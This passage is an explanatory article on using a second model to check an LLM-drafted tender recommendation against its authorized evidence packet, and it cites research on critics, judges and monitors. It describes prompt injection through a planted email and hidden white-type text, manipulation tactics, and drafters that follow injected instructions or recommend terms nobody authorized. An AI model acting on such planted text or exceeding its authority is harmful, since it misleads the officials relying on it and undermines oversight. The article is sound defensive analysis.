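# Second-model review of a drafted recommendation against its authorized information packet

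## How a second model reviews a recommendation against its source packet

Second-model review is a safeguard for decisions that a large language model helps to prepare. One model reads the material and drafts a recommendation. Before anyone acts on the draft, a separate model call compares it with the information authorized for the decision. This review is meant to catch recommendations that were changed by planted information or by other information that was not authorized.

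The drafter is the model that writes the recommendation, and the action critic, or critic, is the model call that judges it. This critic is unrelated to the critic in reinforcement learning, which estimates future reward. The authorized packet contains the request, the rules and the permitted evidence.

### One tender, two readers

In an invented case, a council office needs a firm to service its boilers for a year and has three bids: Arden at £84,000, Brook at £91,000 and Calder at £97,000. Under the office's written rule, a bidder is eligible only if the national register lists a valid safety certificate for it on the closing date, and the cheapest eligible bid wins. The tender file holds a register extract from that date showing valid certificates for all three firms, so Arden should win.

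Two days later an email arrives from an address nobody in the office recognizes. The sender writes that Arden's certificate lapsed before the closing date, that two other councils have already dropped the firm, and that the office must decide today or go without cover.

The drafter can read the office mailbox as well as the tender file, because bidders send their questions there. It uses both the packet and the email to recommend Brook, on the ground that Arden is cheapest but has no valid certificate. The reasoning is tidy and applies the right rule, but one of its premises came from a stranger's email.

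The critic receives the request, the rule, the three bids, the register extract, and the draft with its stated reasons. It does not receive the email. When it checks the draft against the packet (one requirement at a time, in the more careful designs), it finds a lapsed certificate in the reasons and a valid one in the register extract. It can then give one of three verdicts:

- **Pass:** the draft goes on to the officer who signs.
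- **Return for revision:** the draft goes back to the drafter with a note of the reason that lacks support. This is the right verdict on the draft for Brook.
- **Send to a person:** the critic cannot settle the matter from the packet, perhaps because the register extract is missing, or because the drafter has come back with the same claim a second time.

Red Hat, the software company, describes much the same outcomes for a pair it calls generator and critic. The critic can block an output, send it back for correction or route it to a human.

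The award to Arden is the clean decision, the one the packet alone supports. The draft for Brook is a manipulated decision. A draft can also be wrong without manipulation, for example because the drafter misread a price. A critic should flag that too, but it is a different kind of failure and should be counted separately.

### How outside text changes a draft

The best-known route is prompt injection, in which someone tries to change what a model does by placing text in material it reads. Red Hat explains that this works because current models take in the developer's instructions and the data to be processed as a single stream of text, and nothing in the architecture marks which is which. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the text can be in a web page, a document, a tool's output or a message from another AI agent. In the tender, the sender might add a line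 in white type telling any assistant that handles the file to treat Arden as withdrawn.

Asking the drafter whether it has followed an outsider's instruction is not a reliable check, because it may not know that it has. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports experiments on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and chat, with attackers' instructions hidden in the tool outputs. In the benchmark's standard attack, the planted instruction carries the user's name, and the agents took it for the user's own wish. One agent, gpt-oss, mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of the tool calls it made on injected instructions, and a readout of the models' internal states showed that their belief that the action was authorized went up. The experiments tested tool actions by an unreviewed agent, not recommendations, but a drafter in that state would vouch for its own draft in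 good faith.

The email about Arden, as first told, relies on a false fact, a made-up endorsement of it from two other councils, and a deadline. It contains no hidden command to the software. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that includes this kind of pressure. For each case, they fixed the user's constraints and three possible decisions, wrote two to five pieces of clean evidence, and derived the correct decision from those alone. They only then wrote two to five manipulated pieces, each arguing for a different decision. They removed the labels, shuffled all the evidence together and gave it to the model.

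Their manipulations fall into nine classes: scarcity, incentives, fake evidence, authority, social proof, misleading comparison, false certainty, emotion and selective framing. In the financial cases, some attacks push a risky choice, while others exaggerate a risk or stress what is missing from the file. The second kind deserves attention because a drafter that drops Arden over a safety rumour looks prudent.

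With no special prompting, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the correct decision in 87.87% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 84.11%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 53.74%. Huang and colleagues also saw GPT-5.5 change financial recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and urgency, even though it had been given the client's liquidity constraints. These results measure drafters working without a critic, on cases that all contain manipulation. Manipulation did not cause every error; among the models that the researchers trained to resist it, the main remaining failure was bad reasoning over genuine evidence.

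It is much less clear how often a real office would encounter such text. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injection attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. We can't estimate from that growth rate how many tender mailboxes contain such an attempt.

### True, supported, and allowed to count

The email raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether Arden's certificate has lapsed, whether the packet supports the claim that it has, and whether an email from an unknown sender may count in this decision at all.

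The critic in the tender case answers the second question, and it can answer the third if the packet records who supplied each item and with what authority (its provenance). It cannot answer the first. If the stranger is right and the register was out of date, the critic still returns the draft for Brook. That is correct on the critic's terms, since the office's rule depends on the register and the register lists a valid certificate. But the office would certainly want to know about the error, so a person should ask the registrar and put a corrected extract in the packet, which would change the clean decision. The opposite case is worse, because if Arden had got a false entry into the register, the critic would pass the award without objection.

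Huang and colleagues build this separation into their definition of the correct decision:

$$d^* = \arg\max_{o \in D} V(o \mid K, Q, S, X_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $D$ is the set of options and $V$ is the value of an option $o$, given the user's hard constraints $K$, preferences $Q$, authorized sources $S$ and the context without its manipulated part, $X_{\text{clean}}$. For the tender, $K$ is the certificate requirement, $Q$ is the preference for a low price, and $S$ is the bids and the register extract. The formula excludes the outside claims, whether or not they are true.

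A sentence can support a recommendation without having the standing to justify it. If a clerk saves the stranger's email in the tender folder, a critic that only looks for matching text will find support for the lapse there, even though nothing shows why the email should count. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) frames the test as asking under what authority an action is sanctioned, then identifies a weakness in it. An attacker who cannot hide where a message comes from can still influence the model's judgment of what is legitimate. For example, the stranger could write a second email, harder to dismiss than the first, that admits to being from a stranger but argues that public bodies have a duty to act on any safety report, whoever sends it.

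A draft can recommend something nobody authorized even when every statement in it is well supported. Suppose the office asked for a one-year contract, and the drafter recommends Arden and adds that the office should take the discounted three-year term offered in Arden's bid. The longer contract might suit the office very well, and nobody planted anything, but nobody authorized a three-year term. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) treats staying within the authority granted as a separate condition for a safe action, alongside accomplishing what the user intends and being free of injected control.

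*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying mistake authority confusion. In the paper's example, an agent correctly copies a valid email address from a document, but the address may belong to someone who should not receive the message. The paper argues that untrusted material may inform an agent's reasoning, but only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorize the agent's actions.

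AIRGuard is a software layer that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, so its results apply to the review of recommendations only by analogy. On a set of 150 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, attacks succeeded 22% of the time with no defence, 17% when the researchers only wrote the policy into the agent's prompt, and 4% when the separate layer enforced it. The agent completed 86% of the harmless tasks without the layer and 75% with it. Writing the policy into a drafter's prompt therefore probably helps a little, and a check outside the drafter can help much more, but its effect on legitimate work also has to be measured.

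### What a flag is worth

A critic's catch rate is the share of manipulated decisions it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound drafts it flags, where a flag is either verdict other than a pass. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a critic that flags everything has a perfect catch rate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* makes the related point that a defence can lower attack success by refusing many harmless actions, and therefore recommends reporting both outcomes.

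In an invented example, the office handles 1,000 drafts, of which 20 are manipulated and 980 are sound. The critic catches 80% of the manipulated drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated drafts | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound drafts | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All drafts | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Of the 65 flags, 16 are right, or about one in four. Most flags are wrong because manipulation is rare. The critic catches 80% of the 20 manipulated drafts, which is 16, but it also flags 5% of the 980 unmanipulated drafts, which is 49. Of the 935 drafts that pass, 4 are manipulated, or about 0.4%, compared with 2% before the review.

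Raising the catch rate would hardly increase the share of flags that are correct. Even if the critic caught all 20, only 20 of its 69 flags would be correct, which is fewer than one in three. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% helps far more, because it leaves about 10 false flags alongside the 16 correct ones.

Whether one valid flag in four is tolerable depends on where the flags go. A needless return to the drafter takes another model call or two. A needless referral to a person takes attention, and people pay less attention as these referrals accumulate. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, feared that users asked to approve an assistant's actions would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. An officer who has found three out of four flags to be empty is likely to develop the same habit.

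The 80% figure has to come from drafts in which the drafter was actually misled. Two models can fail on the same cases more often than chance would predict (correlated errors), and a critic that catches crude errors written for a test may miss the ones that misled the drafter.

### Other names, and the proposal of 2023

"Action critic" is not a settled term. Google calls the reviewer in its Chrome browser "User Alignment Critic". Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* uses "Action Safety Agent" for a reviewer that compares the user's request, the steps so far and the exact action about to happen. Google Cloud's *semantic governance overview* describes "semantic governance policies", which check an agent's proposed tool calls against the user's intent and the organization's business rules. OpenAI calls the reviewer in its coding agent Codex "Auto-review". OpenAI's *Auto-review*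 describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which fits the Google products too. The reviewing model replaces a person who would have approved the action, and the agent may do no more than before. These products review actions such as commands, clicks and tool calls, and none of them is a tender critic with an eligibility rule and a packet of evidence.

Second-model review derives partly from a two-model assistant that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in April 2023. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under a label such as VAR1. The quarantined model summarizes VAR1, and the controller stores the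 summary as VAR2. The privileged model then tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user, without ever reading the email or the summary itself.

Willison's earlier two-model design protects against prompt injection by keeping the models apart; neither model reviews a recommendation drafted by the other. He was sceptical of using AI to detect injections because nobody can predict every form of attack, and he called his own solution "pretty bad" because it was complex and would make the user experience worse. In April 2025 he added a note that CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, addressed a flaw in it. CaMeL keeps the two models and adds an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts tool calls accordingly. SC Media reports that no mainstream agent software has adopted either design in full.

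Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, still names both as partial inspirations for Chrome's critic. Red Hat also calls its generator and critic a "dual LLM" pattern. This can cause confusion, because Willison's 2023 design never lets the trusted model see free text from a model that has read untrusted material, and a critic of this kind has to read such text. In Brook's case, the model that wrote the draft had read the stranger's email, and the critic cannot judge the draft's stated reasons without reading them.

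## Comparing a draft with the packet, requirement by requirement

A critic could read the packet and the draft and give one overall verdict. A more careful critic breaks the comparison into small questions, each of which a person could check against the packet:

1. List the packet's requirements and every option to which they apply.
2. Split the draft into separate claims.
3. Trace each claim to the item in the packet that bears on it.
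4. Mark each claim supported, contradicted or absent, where absent means that nothing in the packet bears on it.
5. Look for evidence in the packet that the draft omits.
6. Apply the rule to the supported claims and the omitted evidence, and decide whether they justify the recommendation.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes guidelines that suit the first step. Each checklist item should test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer, and contain all the information the judge needs. Most items that contain "and" should become two. In the boiler tender, "the bidder is eligible and cheapest" would become separate questions, including "Does the register extract for the closing date list a valid certificate for Arden?"

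Two drafts for that tender might both recommend Brook. One repeats the claims in the stranger's email that Arden's certificate has lapsed and that two other councils have dropped the firm. The other never mentions Arden. It compares Brook with Calder, cites both prices and both certificates correctly, and recommends Brook as the cheaper bid. A hidden instruction to treat Arden as withdrawn could produce this second draft.

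| | Packet | Lapsed-certificate draft | Two-bid draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden's price | £84,000 | Supported | Omitted |
| Arden's certificate | Valid | Contradicted | Omitted |
| Other councils have dropped Arden | Nothing | Absent | Not claimed |
| Brook's price | £91,000 | Supported | Supported |
| Brook's certificate | Valid | Supported | Supported |
| Calder's price | £97,000 | Omitted | Supported |
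| Calder's certificate | Valid | Omitted | Supported |
| Does the rule justify Brook? | No: Arden is eligible and cheaper | No | No |

Steps two to four check whether a draft's claims are supported. They immediately reveal the flaw in the lapsed-certificate draft. But every claim in the two-bid draft is true and has a source, so a critic that stopped at step four would pass it.

The lapsed-certificate draft also omits a bidder, Calder. This omission is harmless because Calder's bid is the most expensive and cannot win while either of the other bidders is eligible. So the critic has to notice omissions and judge whether they matter.

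### Evidence that the draft leaves out

Models are bad at noticing what is missing when the question is open-ended. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured this on clinical notes that software drafts from consultations, not on recommendations. Each of its 500 pairs had one sound note and one with a single planted error, either a fact removed or something added or altered. A second model then read the transcript and judged the notes.

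Eight judge designs scored the flawed note below the sound version of the same note 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact had been removed. Guessing would give 50%. Telling the judge to check for completeness, asking it eight times, and letting an optimizer rewrite the prompt did not produce usable detection of removed facts. These changes mostly made the judge flag more or fewer notes overall, whether sound or flawed.

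Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a judge can point to a false statement in the text but not to an omission. Their remedy is to list the facts in the transcript first, without looking at the note, and then check whether the note contains each one. A series of separate calls that did this caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of the sound ones. A single call prompted to follow the same procedure, with more room to reason, caught 36.9% and flagged 6.2%, at roughly a tenth of the cost per note. Though better, it still missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. Both methods failed when the note still mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. The equivalent in the tender would be a draft that gives Arden's price in its background paragraph but leaves Arden out of the comparison.

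A longer list of facts can make the check less useful. One simple version of the method checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the sound notes, because no real note records everything that came up. A tender critic that checked whether a draft mentioned every fact in the file would also flag sound drafts.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance when models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. In a single review condition, the models noticed wrong extra entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. Once the researchers subtracted the alarms that the models also raised on intact lists, detection was 30 percentage points for extra entries and 9 for missing ones, and the figure for missing entries was not clearly different from zero.

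The same study shows a risk in step one. Models were much better at judging whether a given candidate belonged in a set than at listing the whole set. If the critic writes its own checklist and forgets a requirement, later steps won't include it. But when the models could restate a given rule as a small executable test, the test identified the right members almost perfectly. This suggests that the office should have ordinary software run the certificate test on every bid in the folder rather than ask a model to recall which bidders are eligible.

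Omissions may be easier to catch in recommendations than in clinical notes. *AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that models find omissions much more easily when a placeholder marks each gap. As Fox and colleagues point out, nobody reviewing a free-form note knows where to put the placeholders. But a tender office knows how many bids it received, so it can require every draft to contain a row for each one. The two-bid draft would then have an empty row for Arden. No experiment described here tested such a form with a critic, though it would be easy to try.

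### Evidence that can change the decision

The harmless omission of Calder shows why a critic needs some way to tell which evidence matters. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, trained a model to make this distinction with a method they call INTERPACT. They worked with cases under explicit rules, adapted from public datasets of contracts and of eligibility questions. In each case, the evidence leaves every condition satisfied, not satisfied or unknown, and the rule combines those states into a decision:

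$$D(x) = A(c_1(x), \ldots, c_n(x))$$

Here $c_1(x)$ to $c_n(x)$ are the states of the conditions in case $x$, and $A$ is the rule that turns them into an answer of yes, no or insufficient evidence. Some rules require all the conditions, so one failed condition makes the answer no, and if none fails but some are unknown, the evidence is insufficient. Other rules require only one satisfied condition.

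The researchers edit one piece of evidence by deleting it, reversing its meaning, replacing it with a different relevant fact or with something irrelevant, weakening it, or strengthening it. They keep the rule, the other evidence and the states of the other conditions fixed. A model that isn't told which edit was made judges the affected condition from the whole edited case, and the rule then gives the new decision. A piece of evidence is decision-critical if at least one permitted edit to it can change the decision.

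For the tender, the question could be "Should Arden win?" The answer is yes if Arden has a valid certificate and no cheaper bidder has one. Deleting Arden's line from the register makes the first condition unknown and changes the answer from yes to insufficient evidence, so that line is decision-critical. Reversing Calder's line doesn't change the answer. Whether a line is critical also depends on the rest of the case. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a benefit that requires both residency and employment. A mistake about residency can reverse the decision for an applicant with a job, but an applicant without one fails either way.

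Of the 978 edits in the test set, 483 changed the state of the condition, and 256 of those 483 (53%) left the decision unchanged. The proportion depends on how the researchers chose their cases and edits, so it does not estimate how often the same thing happens in an office. But it does show that a list of faulty claims does not settle whether the recommendation is wrong, which is why the critic needs step six.

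#### How the verifier learns

Zhang and colleagues started with Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, and trained it in two stages. It first learned to read an edited case and predict the state of the affected condition and the resulting decision. They froze one copy at that point, to serve as an estimator of the condition. A second copy then learned which decision would follow from each of the three possible states. A fixed calculation joins the two:

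$$p(d) = \sum_{c} q(c)\,R(c,d)$$

$q(c)$ is the estimated probability that the condition is now in state $c$, and $R(c,d)$ is the predicted probability of decision $d$ in that state. The probability that the decision has changed is one minus the value of $p$ for the original decision.

Suppose that after an edit to Arden's register line, there is a 10% probability that the certificate is valid, an 80% probability that it is not, and a 10% probability that its status is unknown. These states lead to yes, no and insufficient evidence, respectively, so the probability that the decision changes from yes is 90%. The same edit to Calder's line gives the same probabilities for Calder's certificate, but every state leads to yes for Arden, so the probability that the decision changes is zero. During training, the researchers also fixed the link from the original state to the original decision, the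 only one they already knew. For each of the other two states, they computed the correct decision from the rule and used it as a training target, even when no edit had produced that state.

In use, the second copy runs alone. It gets the original case with one item of evidence marked and assesses whether a change to that item could change the decision.

#### How well it works

On 207 test items, the trained verifier was right 68.28% of the time, averaged over three runs. The same model without the training scored 60.07%. The best of the six baselines, GenRM, which trains a model to judge whether a proposed answer is correct, scored 63.77%. These figures look less impressive given that 122 of the 207 items were not critical, so answering "not critical" every time would have scored 58.9%. The verifier did better on contracts (73.50%) than on the eligibility questions (61.48%), which are closer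 to a tender.

The verifier did much better when it could compare a case before and after an edit. Given both versions and the original decision, it predicted the new decision correctly 91.41% of the time, against 88.45% for GenRM. A critic with only one packet cannot make that comparison. The verifier also predicted a change of decision for 6.39% of the edits that only paraphrased the evidence or added irrelevant text, compared with 0.09% for GenRM. A critic with this weakness would sometimes object to harmless wording.

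One of the weaker baselines, which estimated every condition and then applied the rule exactly, reached 85.55% on the edited cases. Exact software is still attractive for step six because the office can inspect it and it applies the rule every time, but it can't correct a condition that a model has misjudged.

Zhang and colleagues propose using the verifier to decide which judgments a more capable model should check first. An accuracy of 68% might be enough for that, but not for deciding which evidence to skip. They did not test drafted recommendations, and they covered only rules that require either all of their conditions or any one of them. "The cheapest eligible bid wins" is a comparison, so it fits only after someone rewrites it as yes-or-no conditions, as above.

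### Many requirements in one call

The boiler tender has one certificate rule, one price rule and three bids. A large procurement may have a hundred requirements, and a critic that judges them all in one call tends to judge them less well. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) studied this in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, using model judges that graded legal work and attempts to reproduce research papers, and assessed reports of clinical trials. Experts had already judged the same work. The judges assessed work against a list of criteria, which is close to the critic's task, though none of the work was a recommendation with a packet.

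Sharding means dividing the list of criteria among several calls. Each call gets all the evidence but returns verdicts on only part of the list. To check that any benefit came from the division rather than extra computation, the researchers also gave a single call the combined budget of all the divided calls.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the experts, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On one research submission with 116 criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.604 in a single call, 0.598 in a single call with the larger budget, and 0.789 with the list divided. The larger budget alone did not improve agreement. On legal work, dividing the list produced a smaller gain, from 0.612 to 0.655.

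Akinwande and colleagues explain this as limited attention. They model the chance that a judge flags an unmet criterion as

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{unmet}) = \rho \, g(b/n) \, h(n)$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that the evidence can expose the failure at all, $b$ is the call's budget and $n$ is the number of verdicts it must return. The factor $g$ rises with the budget per verdict, while $h$ falls once $n$ exceeds what the judge can handle. More budget raises $g$ but leaves $h$ alone. In a test with arithmetic problems, with 128 tokens (words or parts of words) for each verdict, agreement fell from 0.839 at eight verdicts per call to 0.615 at 32.

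This is an interpretation of the scores, which don't show what happens inside the model. The judges' own accounts give it some further support. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to report which of 174 criteria it had checked in one call, it listed 16% of them. It also marked as unmet 74% of the criteria that the submission met, so overload can cause false alarms as well as missed faults.

#### Over-acceptance and misses

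Akinwande and colleagues report two error rates. Over-acceptance is the share of unmet criteria that the judge accepts. In these comparisons, their "miss rate" is the share of met criteria that the judge fails to credit, so it measures false alarms rather than missed manipulation. The table gives both rates for one call and for a divided list. It covers adversarial research submissions and non-adversarial legal work.

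| Work and judge | Unmet criteria accepted, one call → divided | Met criteria rejected, one call → divided |
|---|---|---|
| Legal work, Sonnet 4.6 | 41.3% → 31.5% | 1.6% → 8.8% |
| Research submission "Stay on Topic", Opus 4.8 | 7.1% → 4.4% | 28.8% → 9.9% |
| Research submission "Stay on Topic", Sonnet 4.6 | 9.9% → 6.5% | 9.9% → 7.8% |
| Research submission "All-in-one", Sonnet 4.6 | 41.9% → 31.2% | 52.8% → 60.6% |

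Division reduced over-acceptance in every row. It also reduced wrongful rejections on Stay on Topic, but increased them on the legal work and on All-in-one.

The seemingly small increase on legal work matters because these rates are per criterion, while a critic decides about whole drafts. Suppose a critic flags a draft whenever any one of ten requirements appears unmet, and its errors are independent. With an error rate of 1.6% per requirement, it would flag about 15% of sound drafts. At 8.8%, it would flag about 60%. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower both numbers, but the office should still ask whether a requirement could change the decision before sending a draft back over a single negative verdict.

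Checking each requirement separately also does little against a draft that contains a persuasive argument for every requirement. Any reviewer that reads the drafter's explanation faces this problem. For persuasive submissions in the legal tests, Akinwande and colleagues added a model call to generate the opposing argument for each criterion before the judge decided. With Opus 4.8, this cut over-acceptance from 40.2% under division alone to 16.3%, but it raised wrongful rejections from 5.7% to 26.2%, a serious drawback when most drafts are sound.

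#### Where division helps little

Splitting a list doesn't help a judge that can already handle the whole list. Opus 4.8 assessed up to 64 code patches in one call without getting worse, and splitting them up made it slightly less accurate. Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 checked easy facts in short biographies about as well in one call as in several. On the clinical-trial reports, which had 22 standard questions, Haiku 4.5 improved from 0.340 to 0.416 when it answered one question per call, but the two stronger models did not improve. In an arithmetic exercise, a larger budget and an instruction to work step by step fixed the problem completely without splitting the list.

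A single call is therefore probably enough for the boiler tender. A procurement with a hundred requirements that all depend on the same long specification looks more like the research and legal tasks, so it makes sense to divide that list across several calls.

### The cost of separate checks

Checking one requirement per call uses many input tokens because every call rereads the whole packet, and it isn't the most accurate choice either. On Stay on Topic, Sonnet 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.734 with one criterion per call and used 1,155,404 input tokens. With 32 criteria per call, it reached 0.860 and used 50,524 tokens, about one twenty-third as many. The best group size depends on the model and the material, so the office would have to test different sizes on past cases with known answers.

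A cheaper method keeps all the criteria in one call but makes the judge fill in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for each. On legal work, the table scored 0.614, about the same as the 0.611 from splitting the criteria across calls. With 116 criteria, however, Opus 4.8 scored 0.570 with the table and 0.743 with the criteria split into groups of four.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that sending each criterion separately multiplies the number of requests but raises the cost by much less. They also tested two "decision models", which judge every criterion in one request and return probabilities without written explanations. Ordinary language models cost 16 to 357 times as much for the same judging, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. An office could use a decision model for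 a first pass, but it would still need something else to write the note to the drafter.

### Conflicts between requirements

Separate checks can all be correct and still miss a conflict. Suppose the office also requires weekend call-outs and sets a maximum price of £90,000, and Arden offers its basic service for £84,000 or a service with weekend call-outs for £93,000. The draft recommends Arden. One model call checks whether Arden is under the maximum price and finds the £84,000 offer. Another checks whether Arden covers weekends and finds the £93,000 offer. Both correctly return yes, but neither offer meets both requirements.

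Akinwande and colleagues treat their criteria as independent and self-contained, so we can't tell from their results how often division would hide a conflict like this. The nearest evidence is a variation in which they split single criteria into two to four smaller checks, and a final call combined the answers without rereading the work. Compared with plain division, this raised agreement by 0.118 for Sonnet 4.6 on one research submission but lowered it by 0.152 for Opus 4.8 on the legal work. The advice to split every item at "and" therefore needs some restraint, because some requirements only make sense together.

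The tender's price and weekend cover requirements belong in the same group because both depend on which of Arden's offers the office would buy. Each verdict should also be recorded with the offer it is based on. Ordinary software can then detect that one verdict is based on the £84,000 offer and the other on the £93,000 offer, and send the draft back before anyone signs.

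## Reviewers shown the drafter's reasoning

A draft may also include the drafter's account of its own work, such as "I checked every bidder's certificate and confirmed that Arden's has lapsed." The critic can compare the claim about Arden with the register extract, but nothing in the packet shows whether the drafter checked any certificates.

The critic needs the draft's stated reasons, but not the drafter's description of how careful it was or the private reasoning that some models write before they answer. This extra text might help the critic find the planted email, or it might persuade the critic to agree with the draft.

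Nobody seems to have published an experiment on an "action critic" that compares recommendations with an authorized packet. The closest test is an audit of restaurant recommendations.

### The restaurant audit

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, told five language models to act as independent quality-control reviewers. Each of the 19 tasks includes a request with several criteria that must all be met, a list of restaurants, excerpts from real Yelp reviews, and an assistant's recommendation. The recommendation is either the best option or one that violates exactly one criterion. The reviewer always sees the excerpt that reveals the violation.

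In one task, the user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville, with good food, good service and a modest bill. The correct recommendation is Le Sel. The flawed one is Chateau West, where a customer complains of an "$80 substandard meal for two". The list of candidates also puts Chateau West in a higher price tier than Le Sel, so this error is not hard to find.

The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed and varied the reasoning shown with them, which they wrote from templates. Some reviewers saw no reasoning. Others saw a four-step summary, or a longer version that went through the criteria one at a time and declared each satisfied. The longest version added a claim that the drafter had re-examined one particular criterion. This claim was false when the recommendation was flawed, because the recommendation violated that criterion.

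The researchers also varied whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. Without the name, a reviewer could read the complaint about the bill but not tell which restaurant it concerned. Three runs of every combination produced 4,551 usable judgments.

Reviewers did not simply believe the drafter's claim to have checked, which is the usual worry about showing them its reasoning. They caught 99.3% of the flawed recommendations when they saw no reasoning and 100% when they saw either of the two longest versions of it. In 98% of the catches, they named the criterion that was violated.

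Reviewers rejected more correct recommendations when they saw the drafter's reasoning. The table shows the share of correct recommendations that three of the reviewers rejected with no reasoning and with the longest version of it.

| Reviewer | Excerpts without restaurant names | Excerpts with restaurant names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
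| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

The other two reviewers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. Without restaurant names, their false alarm rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, but neither trend was statistically significant. Both models come from Anthropic, so the audit can't show why they changed less.

Chen and colleagues also classified the reasons reviewers gave for their 934 false alarms. When the excerpts had no names, about 60% of the reasons were that the reviewer could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Adding the names eliminated this complaint. About half of the remaining false alarms came from reviewers who rejected a restaurant because no excerpt confirmed one of the criteria.

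A critic reviewing tenders could easily do the same. Suppose the draft for Arden says "I verified that Arden has enough engineers for the winter." Neither the office's rule nor the packet mentions engineers. A critic that demands proof of every claim will send back a good recommendation because the drafter claimed to have made an irrelevant check. The office can reduce this risk by labelling every document with the bidder it concerns and telling the critic which requirements need positive proof. The audit supports using the labels, but it did not test the instruction about proof.

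Confidence scores would not have helped identify errors by the worst reviewer, Qwen3-Next. Its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

The displayed reasoning in these tasks claimed diligence but brought in no outside facts, whereas the draft for Brook in the boiler tender repeats a stranger's story about a lapsed certificate and two worried councils. A reviewer that ignores "I checked this carefully" might still believe a convincing story, particularly if the packet contradicts it less plainly than the register extract does.

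### Strictness and the ability to tell drafts apart

A critic can miss more manipulated drafts because it has become worse at recognizing them or because its threshold for flagging a draft has risen. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates these two changes.

Suppose that every draft gives the critic some impression of how suspicious it is. Sound drafts vary around a low average and manipulated drafts around a higher one, and the critic flags everything above a threshold. If $H$ is the catch rate and $F$ is the false alarm rate, then

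$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and is positive for a lenient critic and negative for a strict one.

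The next table applies three invented critics to the 1,000 drafts from the earlier example, of which 20 are manipulated.

| Critic | Catch rate | False alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ | Manipulated drafts caught | Sound drafts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 97.7% | 50% | 2 | −1 | about 20 | 490 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | about 17 | 157 |
| Lenient | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 | 10 | 23 |

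If persuasive reasoning turns the neutral critic into the lenient one, the critic misses 10 manipulated drafts instead of 3, although it can still tell sound drafts from manipulated ones just as well as before. The office would need to move the threshold rather than get a more capable model. Accuracy alone would not show that the threshold had moved. On a test set with equal numbers of sound and manipulated drafts, the neutral critic is right 84% of the time and the other two critics are each right 74% of the time.

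The reviewers in the restaurant audit became stricter when shown the drafter's reasoning. On excerpts without restaurant names, accuracy across all five reviewers fell from 80% with no reasoning to 70% with the longest version of it. $d'$ went from 2.42 to 2.68, and $c$ from −0.94 to −1.58. The change in $c$ is convincing because false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. The $d'$ figures are less reliable than they look, because when a reviewer catches nearly everything, a few more or fewer misses can change $d'$ a lot.

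Chen and colleagues calculated the effects of the stricter threshold. Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, showing reviewers detailed reasoning would prevent 7 missed errors and cause 105 additional false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. That break-even ratio depends heavily on the share of drafts that are flawed. If only 2% were flawed, as in the invented tender office, the same rates would raise it above 700.

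### Judges with nothing to check against

Seeing the drafter's reasoning can make a reviewer more lenient when there is no packet to check it against. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked models to judge short answers to factual questions without consulting any documents. The models judged each answer first on its own and then with the reasoning that had produced it. In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and got only 23.2% right.

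Tu and colleagues give each kind of error as a share of all answers. Converted into catch rates and false alarm rates, their results for three judges look like this:

| Judge | Wrong answers flagged, answer only → with reasoning | Right answers flagged, answer only → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% |
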